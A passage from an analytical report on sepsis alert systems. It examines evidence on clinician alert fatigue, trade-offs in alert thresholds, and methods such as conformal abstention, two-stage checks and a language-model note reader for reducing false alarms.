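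Examining every flagged patient seems a small burden by comparison. If each false alarm takes ten minutes, staff in the severe sepsis example would spend about 110 hours on false alarms for each death avoided. This estimate assumes that staff examine patients just as carefully after thousands of alarms.

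## Alert fatigue and how it enters the decision

Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians respond less to alerts after seeing many that are false or need no action. It can make lowering the alert threshold counterproductive, because the software detects more septic patients but staff act on fewer of its alerts. Strong evidence shows that most monitor alarms in intensive care need no action and that clinicians dismiss many alerts in electronic records. The evidence that false alarms cause clinicians to respond less is mixed, and very little of it concerns sepsis alerts.

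### Overload and loss of trust

One explanation for alert fatigue is overload, in which clinicians receive too many messages and have too little time or attention to pick out the important ones. Every message adds to the load, whether it is true or false and whichever device it comes from.

The other explanation is loss of trust, often called the cry-wolf effect. Clinicians who learn that a particular alert is usually wrong give the next one less weight. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) describes "probability matching", in which people respond to an alarm about as often as it turns out to be right. It also describes desensitization, in which people respond less to an alert because they have seen it many times, even if it is useful.

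Suppose a hospital doubles its sepsis alerts and the share that are correct stays the same. If alert fatigue comes from overload, staff will respond to a smaller share of the alerts. If it comes from distrust, their response rate should stay about the same, because each alert is as reliable as before. Both mechanisms could operate at once, and most studies can't separate them.

### Bedside monitor alarms

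Much of the research on fatigue concerns bedside monitors, which sound an alarm when a reading such as heart rate or oxygen level crosses a limit. These alarms need attention within seconds or minutes, whereas a sepsis alert is usually a message in the electronic record about a risk that develops over hours.

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from 77 adult intensive care beds in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2.56 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that signalled one of six important heart-rhythm problems and judged 88.8% false. Of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were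 for episodes too short to treat.

An alarm can therefore be correct and still useless. Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, found that the share of alarms needing action ranged from under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care and from 20% to 36% on adult wards. Similarly, a sepsis alert for a patient who is already on the right antibiotics counts as correct in the positive predictive value (PPV), but the doctor may see it as another pointless interruption. The PPV may then overstate how reliable the alerts seem to the people who receive them.

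Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital to find out whether useless alarms slow nurses down (*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*). They timed how long the nurse took to come to the room, or look in, after a new alarm that could have been serious, and counted the useless alarms the patient had triggered in the two hours before it.

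| Useless alarms from the same patient in the past two hours | Response time, intensive care | Response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These times come from a statistical model fitted to 647 alarms. The observed median response time on the ward was lower after 80 or more useless alarms (8.3 minutes) than after fewer than 30 (9.8 minutes). The difference came from the slowest responses. After 80 or more useless alarms, a quarter of alarms went unanswered for almost an hour or longer, compared with about 18 minutes or longer after fewer than 30.

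The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the patients were. It also counted only alarms from the same patient. A nurse who has found a loose sensor three times has good reason to expect that patient's next alarm to be false, but may still hurry to other patients' alarms.

A larger study by the same lead researcher did adjust for such differences and found that useless alarms in the past two hours had no effect on response time. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the study covered 38 nurses and 100 children, whose monitors produced 11,745 alarms, only 50 of which needed action. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes overall and 1.2 minutes for alarms that signalled a lethal heart rhythm. Nurses with a single patient responded in 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 minutes for those with more than two.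 Nurses also responded about twice as fast to patients who had already had an alarm that needed action.

This suggests that nurses judge which alarms are likely to matter and that workload limits how fast they can respond. It doesn't rule out a slower loss of trust. Nurses with less than a year of experience responded in 4.4 minutes and the others in 8.8, which fits such a loss, although experienced nurses may also be better at judging which alarms can wait. When only one alarm in 235 needs action, two more hours of useless alarms may change little for a nurse who has already worked with them for a year or more.

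Paine and colleagues found only one other study that related the number of alarms to response time. On an adult orthopaedic ward, nurses took 58 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds to respond to those with the fewest. The number of false alarms made no detectable difference to response time, which suggests that nurses were slower because they were overloaded rather than because they trusted the alarms less.

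These results apply only partly to sepsis. In septic shock, the California estimate of 1.8 extra deaths per 100 patients for each hour of delay implies about two more deaths per 1,000 patients if nurses arrive six minutes later. Far more patients would die if nurses never came, but the studies of response time provide little evidence of how often that happens.

The two explanations also lead to different priorities in intensive care. In the Berlin study, muted sepsis alerts came about three times a day for each patient without sepsis, which would add less than 2% to the audible alarms that Drew and colleagues counted. If overload is the main problem, reducing sepsis alerts would bring little relief, and the hospital should start by reducing alarms from the monitors. If staff judge each kind of alert by how often it has been right, the sepsis software's false alarms matter much more.

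### Alerts in the electronic record

Alerts in electronic health records usually appear as a pop-up when a clinician opens a chart or prescribes a drug. Clinicians override 49–96% of alerts, according to reviews cited by Ancker and colleagues. An override is not necessarily a mistake, because the clinician may have information that the software lacks.

Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to 2013. Their records contained about 1.27 million reminders (for example, about vaccinations or diabetes tests) and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

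Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. These are relative reductions, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more reminder per visit. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

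If more reminders really cause lower acceptance, adding one eventually reduces the total number that clinicians accept. If each additional reminder lowers the acceptance rate by 30%, that total peaks at about three reminders per visit, because a fourth lowers acceptance of the others by more than it adds. The typical clinician in the study received 3.2.

However, the analysis compared clinicians with one another, so those who received more reminders may have had different patients or habits. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeated reminders when they had overridden the first one, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. This difference isn't necessarily due to fatigue either, because the reason for the first override may still apply. For example, a patient who refused a vaccine in March may refuse it again in June.

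Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitization. They tracked six new reminders and saw an early peak and then a decline in only one, for flu vaccination, which the season probably explains. But six is a small number, and they cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Override rates are a crude measure of alert fatigue. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia about alerts of all kinds. Some had stopped noticing certain alerts, while others recognised them by their colour or title and closed them without reading further. Yet some said that an alert they dismissed at once had still been a useful prompt. Others read alerts more carefully after making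 an error, but returned to their old habit when nothing else went wrong.

### What staff report about sepsis alerts

The most detailed figures on sepsis alerts come from a children's intensive care unit in Michigan. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* (Sears, Coughlin and colleagues, 2024) describes a score based on vital signs that prompts the nurse to answer seven questions. A team meets at the bedside if the answers total at least 4 points out of 10. The nurse can reach 4 points just by answering that they are extremely concerned about sepsis.

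| | November 2019 – January 2020 | November 2020 – January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 895 | 925 |
| Patients with an alert | 406 | 140 |
| Repeat alerts | 54% | 51% |
| Nurse screens completed | 503 | 532 |
| Positive screens | 40 (8%) | 12 (2%) |

The drop in positive screens could mean that nurses had begun to click through the questions. But the later alerts came from a third as many patients, so nurses were often rescreening the same child, and children may have had fewer infections during the pandemic. The number of completed screens did not fall, but this is weak evidence that nurses remained willing to do them, because the software repeated the alert until they completed the form, and it notified the charge nurse after 15 minutes.

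Some of the false alarms had obvious causes. Routine care such as breathing treatments triggered 15% of the alerts in the first period. In one case, during chest physiotherapy with a mechanical vest, a therapist confirmed a heart rate of 531 in the record.

Many correct alerts came too late to be useful. Of 39 doctors and nurse practitioners who answered a survey, 32 said the bedside meeting usually took place after the team had recognised sepsis and started treatment. Even so, 17 said the meeting had led to changes in care. The nurses were more positive, and 72% of the 92 who responded thought the meetings benefited patients.

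At a Pennsylvania hospital, a SIRS-based alert for adults appeared every time a doctor opened the chart of a patient who met the criteria. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) reports a 2022 survey in which 50 of the 80 trainee doctors who knew of the alert said it caused fatigue. Of the 67 trainees who found the alert or its treatment guide unhelpful, three-quarters said one reason was that the alert flagged patients without sepsis, and 69% said it flagged patients already under treatment. Fifty-nine of the 67 agreed with the hospital's plan to switch the alert off while it redesigned the system. Only 14% of the invited trainees responded, and those most annoyed by the alert were probably the most likely to respond.

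Part of the annoyance came from the alert's design. Almost half of the trainees who were familiar with the alert didn't know how to suppress it. Some options on the screen would have silenced it temporarily, but the screen didn't indicate which ones.

Staff in Chicago responded more favourably to the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with five nurses and five resident doctors. All five who saw the alert once a day or less viewed it positively, compared with one of the five who saw it several times a day. This pattern fits alert fatigue, but those who saw the alert more often may also work in places where the model performs worst. Staff described stress from constant alerts in intensive care and predictable false alarms after surgery. They dismissed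 alerts when they disagreed with them, when they had already begun a sepsis evaluation, when they were not on the patient's team, or when another patient needed them urgently.

In Hagland's *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (2026), the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise welcomes models that detect sepsis from small changes over several hours. But he warns that developers often build tools without nurses' input, which can add to nurses' work.

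These studies show that clinicians find the alerts tiring and often redundant, but not how many septic patients go without timely treatment as a result. None of the studies compares how staff respond to a true sepsis alert after many false alerts with how they respond after few.

### Reports of harm

The evidence that fatigue harms patients comes mainly from investigations of individual deaths. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in a US hospital after several low-heart-rate alarms that no one on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites 566 alarm-related deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration.

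Such reports show that patients can die when alarms are ignored, but they can't show how often fatigue is the cause, because "alarm-related" also covers other failures. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) includes a death after staff turned off the alarms following an operation and didn't turn them back on. They may simply have forgotten. The review covers 13 studies, and much of its evidence is nurses' own accounts of headaches, stress and ignored alarms.

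*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reports that staff in trials of wearable monitors sometimes disabled alarms on purpose because there were too many. Disabling an alarm leads to harm more directly than responding slowly, because a disabled alarm can't warn anyone. The review found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies.

For sepsis alerts, the link between alert fatigue and patient harm is an inference. An ignored alert can delay treatment, and late treatment probably leads to more deaths. But if doctors mostly ignore alerts about patients they are already treating, ignoring them would harm few patients.

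### How a lower threshold can reach fewer patients

Alert fatigue links false alarms to missed cases. A false alarm makes a clinician less likely to act on a later true one, perhaps for a different patient. That patient may then go untreated even though the software detected the sepsis.

The share of septic patients on whom staff act because of an alert is the model's sensitivity multiplied by the response rate. Suppose a hospital lowers its threshold, which raises sensitivity from 70% to 85%, but the additional false alarms reduce the response from 80% to 60%:

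| Per 100 septic patients | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | 30 | 15 |
| Alert, but no response | 14 | 34 |
| Alert and response | 56 | 51 |

A report on the software alone would show half as many missed cases, but staff now act on five fewer cases because their response rate has fallen by a quarter, while sensitivity has risen by only about a fifth. With the lower threshold, staff would act on more cases than before only if they still responded to more than 66% of alerts.

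The example assumes that clinicians are equally likely to respond to an alert for any septic patient. In practice, clinicians with alert fatigue may still act on the alerts that look most serious and mainly miss patients with vague symptoms. Those are also the patients for whom an alert could add most to the clinician's own judgement.

The harm assigned to a false alarm should include its effect on later patients. Suppose a false alarm wastes 1 unit of staff time, a missed case does harm equivalent to 9 units, and staff respond to 80% of alerts. Without fatigue, the system should alert when the probability of sepsis exceeds 1/(1 + 0.8 × 9), or about 12%. If each false alarm also lowers the chance of a response to each of the next five true alerts by two percentage points, it adds 5 × 0.02 × 9 = 0.9 units of expected harm. The total for a false alarm is then 1.9 units, and the threshold rises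 to 1.9/(1.9 + 7.2), or about 21%.

This calculation leaves out the possibility that a true alert restores some trust, which would lower the threshold again. If overload is the problem, true alerts raise it instead, because they take up attention too. An alert about a patient already under treatment then does harm even though it is correct.

Net benefit can also account for how often staff act on alerts. At a threshold probability of 10%, the detector with 40 true and 95 false alarms per 1,000 stays had a net benefit of 29.4. If staff act on a random 80% of alerts and ignored alerts take no time, the net benefit falls by a fifth to 23.6. A constant response rate reduces net benefit by the same proportion at every threshold, so the best threshold stays the same. If ignored false alarms take as much time as the others, the net benefit falls to 21.4. The best threshold can then move, and it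 moves further if the response rate depends on the number of false alarms.

### Decision models that include the clinician

*Individualized Dynamic Patient Monitoring Under Alarm Fatigue* (Piri, Huh and colleagues, 2022) models vital-sign alarms in intensive care as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The model includes the cry-wolf effect, in which repeated false alarms make clinicians more likely to ignore a real threat. The hidden quantity is the range of readings that is safe for a particular patient. The model starts with an estimate of this range, updates it by Bayes' rule during the stay, and recommends alarms based on the updated estimate.

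Suppose a monitor sounds at a heart rate of 110, and a patient's heart normally beats at 115 (these figures are invented). Each time a nurse finds the patient well, the monitor's model gains evidence that 115 is safe for this person and can raise the limit. But each false alarm also makes the nurse trust the monitor less. The best policy has to weigh the safety of a tight limit against the risk that the nurse will respond less readily if the patient really deteriorates.

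In a numerical case study with data from an intensive care unit, this policy significantly reduced the risk of harm compared with current ways of setting alarms. The result comes from a calculation, not a trial, so it depends on the model's assumption about how much false alarms reduce the response to alarms. Some of the gain may come from fitting the limits to each patient, which would cut false alarms even if fatigue didn't exist.

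Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer (2021), in *To Catch a Killer*, apply a related idea to sepsis alerts. They use a Markov decision process with no hidden state to decide when to alert on each patient, allowing for how likely caregivers are to comply. They found that accounting for compliance is necessary when it varies during a patient's stay. A system might do better to wait an hour if staff are much more likely to act on the alert then, but waiting brings no such gain if compliance stays the same.

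Ayvaci and colleagues tested the policy on past records from a large US hospital system. It detected 22% more sepsis cases than the hospital's own alerts. When both flagged the same patient, the policy did so 39 hours earlier on average.

Neither figure shows that more patients would get timely treatment. The 22% is hard to judge without the number of false alarms. If an alert comes 39 hours earlier, the patient may still look well, and the clinician is then more likely to dismiss it. Past records can't show how staff would have responded to alerts they never received.

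A model of a whole ward would also need to link the patients. One nurse may look after several patients, and distrust caused by one patient's alerts may affect how the nurse responds to alerts for the others, so the model's state would have to include the nurse's recent experience with all of them. A policy could then withhold a doubtful alert for one patient so that the nurse is more likely to respond to an alert for another. Whoever sets the penalties would have to decide whether that is fair to the first patient.

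### How much depends on the response curve

These models need to know how the chance of a response changes with the number of recent false alarms, and how quickly it recovers. The best threshold can change completely with that relationship. At Mass General Brigham, the second Epic model caught 82% of septic patients at a threshold of 9, with a PPV of 11%. A higher threshold caught 60% with a PPV of 20%, and would have flagged fewer than half as many patients. The alerts ran silently, so nobody knows how staff would have responded, but two simple assumptions give opposite answers:

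| Assumed response to alerts | Septic patients acted on, lower threshold | Septic patients acted on, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 80% at either threshold | 66% | 48% |
| Equal to the PPV (probability matching) | 9% | 12% |

Strict probability matching is probably too pessimistic, because a clinician can look at the patient's record before deciding whether to act, and a missed case is much worse than a wasted check. If staff respond to 80% of alerts at the higher threshold, they reach more patients at the lower one as long as they respond to at least 59% of its alerts. None of the sepsis alert studies described here measured response rates precisely enough to tell whether they would stay above 59%.

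The available estimates can't be applied directly to sepsis alerts. The 30% reduction that Ancker and colleagues found applies to reminders in primary care, where postponing a vaccination is rarely dangerous. The filmed nurses were responding to monitor alarms, and the findings of the two studies conflict on whether recent useless alarms affect the response. The doctors in Australia described habits that broke after an error and later returned, which suggests that trust can recover but gives no rate to use in a model.

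Questionnaires don't provide the missing number either. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue, and that evidence is lacking on how strongly it is linked to the number of alarms. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), a survey of 70 nurses at a German university hospital, those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked less. The survey was small, and a nurse who feels exhausted by alarms may still answer them.

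A hospital could measure how the alert threshold affects staff response by randomly assigning wards to different thresholds and recording how often staff examine or treat the patients who trigger alerts. To separate loss of trust from overload, it would need to vary the share of alerts that are correct while keeping the total number of alerts the same. The comparison should run for several months, because staff may respond unusually well to a new alert in its first weeks.

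## Ways to reduce false alarms and what they give up

Hospitals can reduce false alarms by raising the alert threshold, withholding scores for unfamiliar patients, checking alerts before they reach staff, or alerting only when a patient's risk rises or stays high. All of these methods miss some septic patients or flag them later. The largest reported reduction at nearly the same sensitivity comes from a language model that reads doctors' notes. It cut false alarms by about three-quarters in two emergency departments, although a lenient scoring rule inflates the result.

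### Raising the threshold

*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (Brown, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes how an emergency department in Utah chose its alert threshold. Clinicians decided in advance that the software should find 80% of patients with severe sepsis or septic shock and produce fewer than 15 false alarms a day. Over 15 months, 352 of 93,773 visits involved sepsis.

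| Threshold | Sensitivity | PPV | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 54.3% | 11.4% | 3.3 |
| 0.097 | 70.2% | 7.8% | 6.4 |
| 0.05 (chosen) | 76.4% | 5.8% | 9.6 |
| 0.036 | 80.1% | 4.9% | 12.0 |
| 0.026 | 85.2% | 4.2% | 15.0 |
| 0.017 | 89.2% | 3.3% | 20.3 |

A threshold of 0.036 would have met both targets. The team had chosen 0.05 before launch to avoid alert fatigue, because an earlier screening effort had produced so many false alarms that clinicians stopped engaging with it. Compared with 0.036, the 0.05 threshold avoided about 1,090 false alarms over the 15 months but missed 13 more septic patients. Triage nurses caught five of those 13 through a separate screen, which left eight additional missed patients, or one for about every 136 false alarms avoided. Whether the tradeoff was worthwhile depends on how much better staff responded to the remaining alerts, which the study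 didn't measure.

The PPVs are probably underestimates, because Brown and colleagues looked for sepsis mainly among patients who went straight to intensive care. An alert for a patient with milder sepsis who went to a ward counted as false.

The team also moved the alert from 60 to 90 minutes after arrival. Clinicians tended to reject alerts based on vital signs alone, and the extra half hour allowed more white cell counts to come back. The alert was barely more accurate, but clinicians trusted it much more. On the California estimates, delaying treatment by half an hour leads to about two extra deaths per 1,000 patients with severe sepsis and nine per 1,000 in shock. The later alert could still save lives overall if enough of the clinicians who would have dismissed the earlier one act on it.

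SepsisFinder, a model for patients outside intensive care, shows the same trade-off over a wider range. In *Predicting sepsis onset using a machine learned causal probabilistic network algorithm*, Valik, Ward and colleagues (2023) tested it on 26,550 Swedish hospital admissions, 9.8% of which involved sepsis. They counted an alarm as true if sepsis began within 48 hours.

| Sensitivity | Alarms | False alarms per true alarm | Median lead time |
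|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,798 | 2.5 | 1 hour |
| 42% | 5,576 | 4.1 | 1 hour |
| 85% | 24,006 | 9.9 | 2 hours |

These averages understate how many false alarms it takes to find the last cases. Raising sensitivity from 20% to 42% adds 5.5 false alarms for each extra septic patient found, while raising it from 42% to 85% adds 15.6. A hospital that considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm should accept the first increase and reject the second, although a threshold in between might be better still.

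High sensitivity also brings many more false alarms per true alarm later in the stay. For sepsis that began more than four days after admission, the PPV at 85% sensitivity was 1.3%, or about 76 false alarms for each true one. When Valik and colleagues compared SepsisFinder with a model built from decision trees, the tree model produced fewer false alarms at 42% sensitivity (2.8 per true alarm instead of 4.1) but gave less warning, with a median lead time of zero.

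*From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that staff agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. In its example, a 20-bed intensive care unit scores each patient six times a day, so an alert rate of 5% produces six alerts a day. Staff might accept only two a day, which caps the alert rate at 1.7%, and want at least one in three to be useful. This budget limits their workload, but if exactly one in three alerts is useful, the unit gets about five useful alerts a week, however many patients deteriorate.

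A threshold also has to suit the model it is used with. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a system for predicting any kind of deterioration, with a fixed threshold of 0.72 that was not derived from data. The system almost never alerted, so it raised few false alarms but caught only 12.9% of the stays in which a patient deteriorated.

### Giving no score to unfamiliar patients

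A model is more likely to be wrong about a patient unlike those it was trained on, or one whose record is mostly empty. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can detect such cases, and COMPOSER is a sepsis model that uses it to withhold a score. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe the steps:

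1. A neural network condenses the patient's latest readings into a short list of numbers.
2. The software compares this list with two "trust sets" of past examples, one from septic patients and one from others. The researchers chose these examples by how much data was missing and how badly the model had misjudged them.
3. For each set, the software measures how unusual the new patient is compared with the examples in it.
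4. It then calculates a p-value, the share of examples that are at least as unusual as the new patient.
5. If the p-value is above 0.05 for either set, the model gives a risk score. Otherwise it labels the patient "indeterminate" for that hour.

Suppose the septic and non-septic trust sets each hold 1,000 examples. If 30 septic and 12 non-septic examples are at least as unusual as the new patient, the p-values are 3% and 1.2%, and the patient gets no score. If 80 non-septic examples were at least as unusual instead of 12, the p-value for that set would be 8%, and the model would score the patient. The test checks only whether the patient resembles the examples, so a patient who passes can still get a wrong score.

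The researchers trained COMPOSER in San Diego and tested it on intensive care and emergency patients there and at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. In intensive care at Emory, it produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, or about one a day for each patient. An ordinary neural network with the same inputs produced 0.296, or about seven a day. In the emergency department, the rates were 0.038 for COMPOSER and 0.172 for the ordinary network.

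The 85% reduction in false alarms in intensive care is hard to reconcile with the reported PPV, which rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. About 3% of the hours were septic and the ordinary network had a specificity of 67%, so its PPV per hour could have been at most about 9%. Either Shashikumar and colleagues calculated the 23.0% in some other way, or one of the numbers is wrong. COMPOSER also gives less weight to old readings, which the ordinary network doesn't do, so abstention alone doesn't explain the reduction.

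In intensive care, COMPOSER gave no score in about a quarter of non-septic hours and an eighth of septic ones. In the median test group, only 1.1% of septic patients had no score throughout the period when COMPOSER should have predicted sepsis. Delay is a more likely problem. A patient who has no score at 02:00 and gets a first score at 05:00 counts as detected, but the alert may come three hours late.

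Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. In Physician's Weekly, Wardi compares the label to a physician saying "I'm not sure" and waiting for more data. Unlike a physician, though, the software can't order a test and has to wait until someone else does. The researchers suggest dividing indeterminate cases by cause, so that a patient with too little data might prompt a request for laboratory tests. Sending an alert for every indeterminate case would undo much of the benefit, since about five patients in a 20-bed unit would be indeterminate at any moment. Marking these patients on the patient list without an alert seems more sensible, as it would at least prevent staff from mistaking a missing score for a reassuring one.

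Abstention should help most where patients or records differ from the training data, and results from a second model fit that expectation. In *Time-Series Deep Learning and Conformal Prediction for Improved Sepsis Diagnosis*, Dalal, Ardabili and Bonavia (2024) found that abstention made almost no difference on data from the hospital where they had trained their model. On records from more than 200 other US hospitals, the model made no prediction for about 16% of patients, and false positives six hours before onset fell by 57%. Missed cases fell by 20%, but that count excludes septic patients who got no prediction, even though they got no alert either.

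### Checking an alert before sending it

A hospital can send doubtful cases to a second check instead of withholding a score. If the detector with 40 true alarms and 95 false ones in 1,000 stays is followed by a check that passes 90% of the true alarms and 20% of the false ones, staff receive 36 true alarms and 19 false ones. The PPV rises from 30% to 65%, but sensitivity falls from 80% to 72%.

The hospital can recover the lost cases by lowering the detector's threshold. If the detector then produces 45 true alarms and 190 false ones, the check passes about 40 of the true alarms and 38 of the false ones. Sensitivity is back to about 80%, and the PPV is still above 50%.

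This works well only if the two stages make different mistakes. *Audit of a computerized version of the Manchester triage system* gives results for two screens applied to the same 28,213 emergency visits, 189 of which involved sepsis. One used the SIRS criteria, and the other was the "possible sepsis" category of a standard triage system. The counts for each screen and for either one also show how many patients triggered both:

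| Alert if | True alarms | False alarms | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRS-based screen is positive | 98 | 831 | 52% | 10.5% |
| Triage category is "possible sepsis" | 90 | 179 | 48% | 33% |
| Both | 67 | 115 | 35% | 37% |
| Either | 121 | 895 | 64% | 12% |

The two screens shared 115 false alarms, presumably because a fever and a fast pulse can trigger both. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only about five, and requiring both screens to be positive would have given a PPV of about 90%. Requiring both still more than triples the PPV of the SIRS-based screen alone, but compared with the triage category alone, it raises the PPV very little and loses a quarter of the cases found.

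A nurse can provide more independent information by looking at the patient. In the children's intensive care unit in Michigan, few of the nurses' checks led to a bedside meeting. But a negative check blocked further alerts on that child for six hours, even if the nurse had missed sepsis. Sears and colleagues did not measure how many septic children the nurses screened out.

Another option is to order a laboratory test when a prediction is too uncertain. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) presents a sepsis model that recommends the most informative missing test in such cases. In a simulation on past records, the model predicted sepsis almost as well with 9.6% of the laboratory results as with all of them. The patient still has to wait for the test result, and the simulation doesn't include that delay.

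A further test can also be used to catch cases that the first one missed, rather than to reduce false alarms. *Early Sepsis Detection in Adult Patients with Suspected Sepsis* reports that using two blood markers in sequence reduced missed cases from 12 to 2 among 128 septic emergency patients, raising sensitivity from 90.6% to 98.4%. But the markers were poor at telling septic patients from others, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.65, so this sequence would be a poor way to cut false alarms.

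### A language model that reads the notes

COMPOSER-LLM uses a language model as the second check. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which was built for two emergency departments in San Diego where sepsis deaths had fallen after the original COMPOSER went live. A COMPOSER score above 0.75 triggers an alert directly. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight language model, searches the patient's notes for signs such as chest pain, low urine output or a suspected bacterial infection. A separate program uses Bayes' rule to rank 19 possible diagnoses, including severe sepsis and conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure and a blood clot in the lung. In these cases, the system alerts if severe sepsis ranks in the top five and the language model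 has found a suspected bacterial infection.

The researchers tested it on past records and then ran it silently on live ones for six weeks in 2024.

| | Sensitivity | PPV | False alarms per patient-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records, COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% | 0.037 |
| Past records, with the language model | 72.1% | 52.9% | 0.0087 |
| Silent run, COMPOSER alone | 70.8% | 25.1% | 0.034 |
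| Silent run, with the language model | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.0086 |

Sensitivity hardly changed because the two-stage system starts from a lower threshold. COMPOSER alone alerts at 0.6, while the combined system considers every patient above 0.5 and uses the notes to remove the extra false alarms.

The PPV would probably be lower in use because the evaluation counted true and false alarms differently. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as true if severe sepsis was among the top five diagnoses, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if severe sepsis was ranked first. A patient with heart failure for whom sepsis came third could therefore trigger an alert that wasn't counted as a false alarm. A simpler version that estimated only the likelihood of sepsis, without ranking other diagnoses, had a PPV of 31.9% on the past records. The counting rule may explain some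 of the gap between 31.9% and 52.9%.

The reported sensitivity is also higher than it would be among emergency patients in general. The study included only patients whose COMPOSER score passed 0.5 at least once, so it left out any septic patient whose score stayed below that level.

Using notes also brings back the problem that Kamran and colleagues found in the first Epic model. A note that mentions a suspected bacterial infection often means a doctor already suspects one. The researchers excluded patients who had received antibiotics, but a doctor may write down a suspicion well before the first dose. The system also has to wait for a note. In the silent run it could use unfinished notes, which shortens the delay but gives the language model less text.

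Two physicians on the research team reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert fired. Such an alert could be worthwhile if nobody had yet started treatment, even if the patient never developed sepsis.

The system did much worse when the researchers asked the language model directly whether each uncertain patient had sepsis, with a sensitivity of 34.4% and a PPV of 35.1%. A stronger model might do better today, but the design lets a clinician check which signs led to the alert.

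### Waiting for a rise or a repeat

Many patients in intensive care are at high risk throughout their stay, and their doctors know it. Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, suggest alerting when a patient's risk rises rather than whenever it is high. Their example rule triggers an alert when the predicted risk of death increases by at least half, to a level above 20%. A patient whose risk goes from 14% to 22% would trigger an alert, but one whose risk stays at 40% all day would not.

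Such a rule can miss a slow decline if it compares each risk estimate with the one from an hour earlier. If a patient's risk goes from 20% to 24%, 29% and 35% in successive hours, it never rises by 50% in a single hour, but it rises by 75% in total. Hardt and colleagues avoid this by comparing each new estimate with the risk at the doctor's last round. This also suits the purpose of an alert, which is to tell the doctor something new. However, if the doctor overlooked sepsis on that round, the patient's risk may already have been high, and a risk of 70% cannot rise by half without exceeding 100%.

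Requiring repeated high scores before alerting prevents alerts from brief spikes, such as one caused by a wrongly entered reading. Gupta, Chauhan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI*, use this approach on intensive care records from the 2019 PhysioNet challenge. Their model issues a "warning" in any hour when its estimated probability of sepsis passes 0.5, and an alert after three warnings within five hours.

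| | Any warning | Three warnings in five hours |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| Specificity | 80.1% | 96.8% |
| Median lead time | 6 hours | 4 hours |

The rule removes more than four-fifths of the false alarms, but it misses about one more septic patient in 20 and gives two hours less warning. Some of that delay is unavoidable, because the third hourly warning comes at least two hours after the first.

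Gupta and colleagues report that 3.18% of alerts were false, but half the patients in that test had sepsis. In a second test, 7.2% of patients had sepsis, as in the full data, and the PPV was 70%, so 30% of alerts were false. This test had only 34 septic patients and happened to include some who were easier to detect. With the sensitivities in the table, the PPV at the same 7.2% sepsis rate would be about 27% for single warnings and 68% for alerts.

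Even 68% may be too optimistic for another hospital. The test patients came from the same two hospital systems as the training data, and at a third system the leading challenge entries did worse than never alerting. SepsisAI's utility score of 0.77 is also far above the best entry's 0.43 at those two systems. The large share of septic patients in the test set could explain much of that gap, because it reduces the effect of false alarms on the score.

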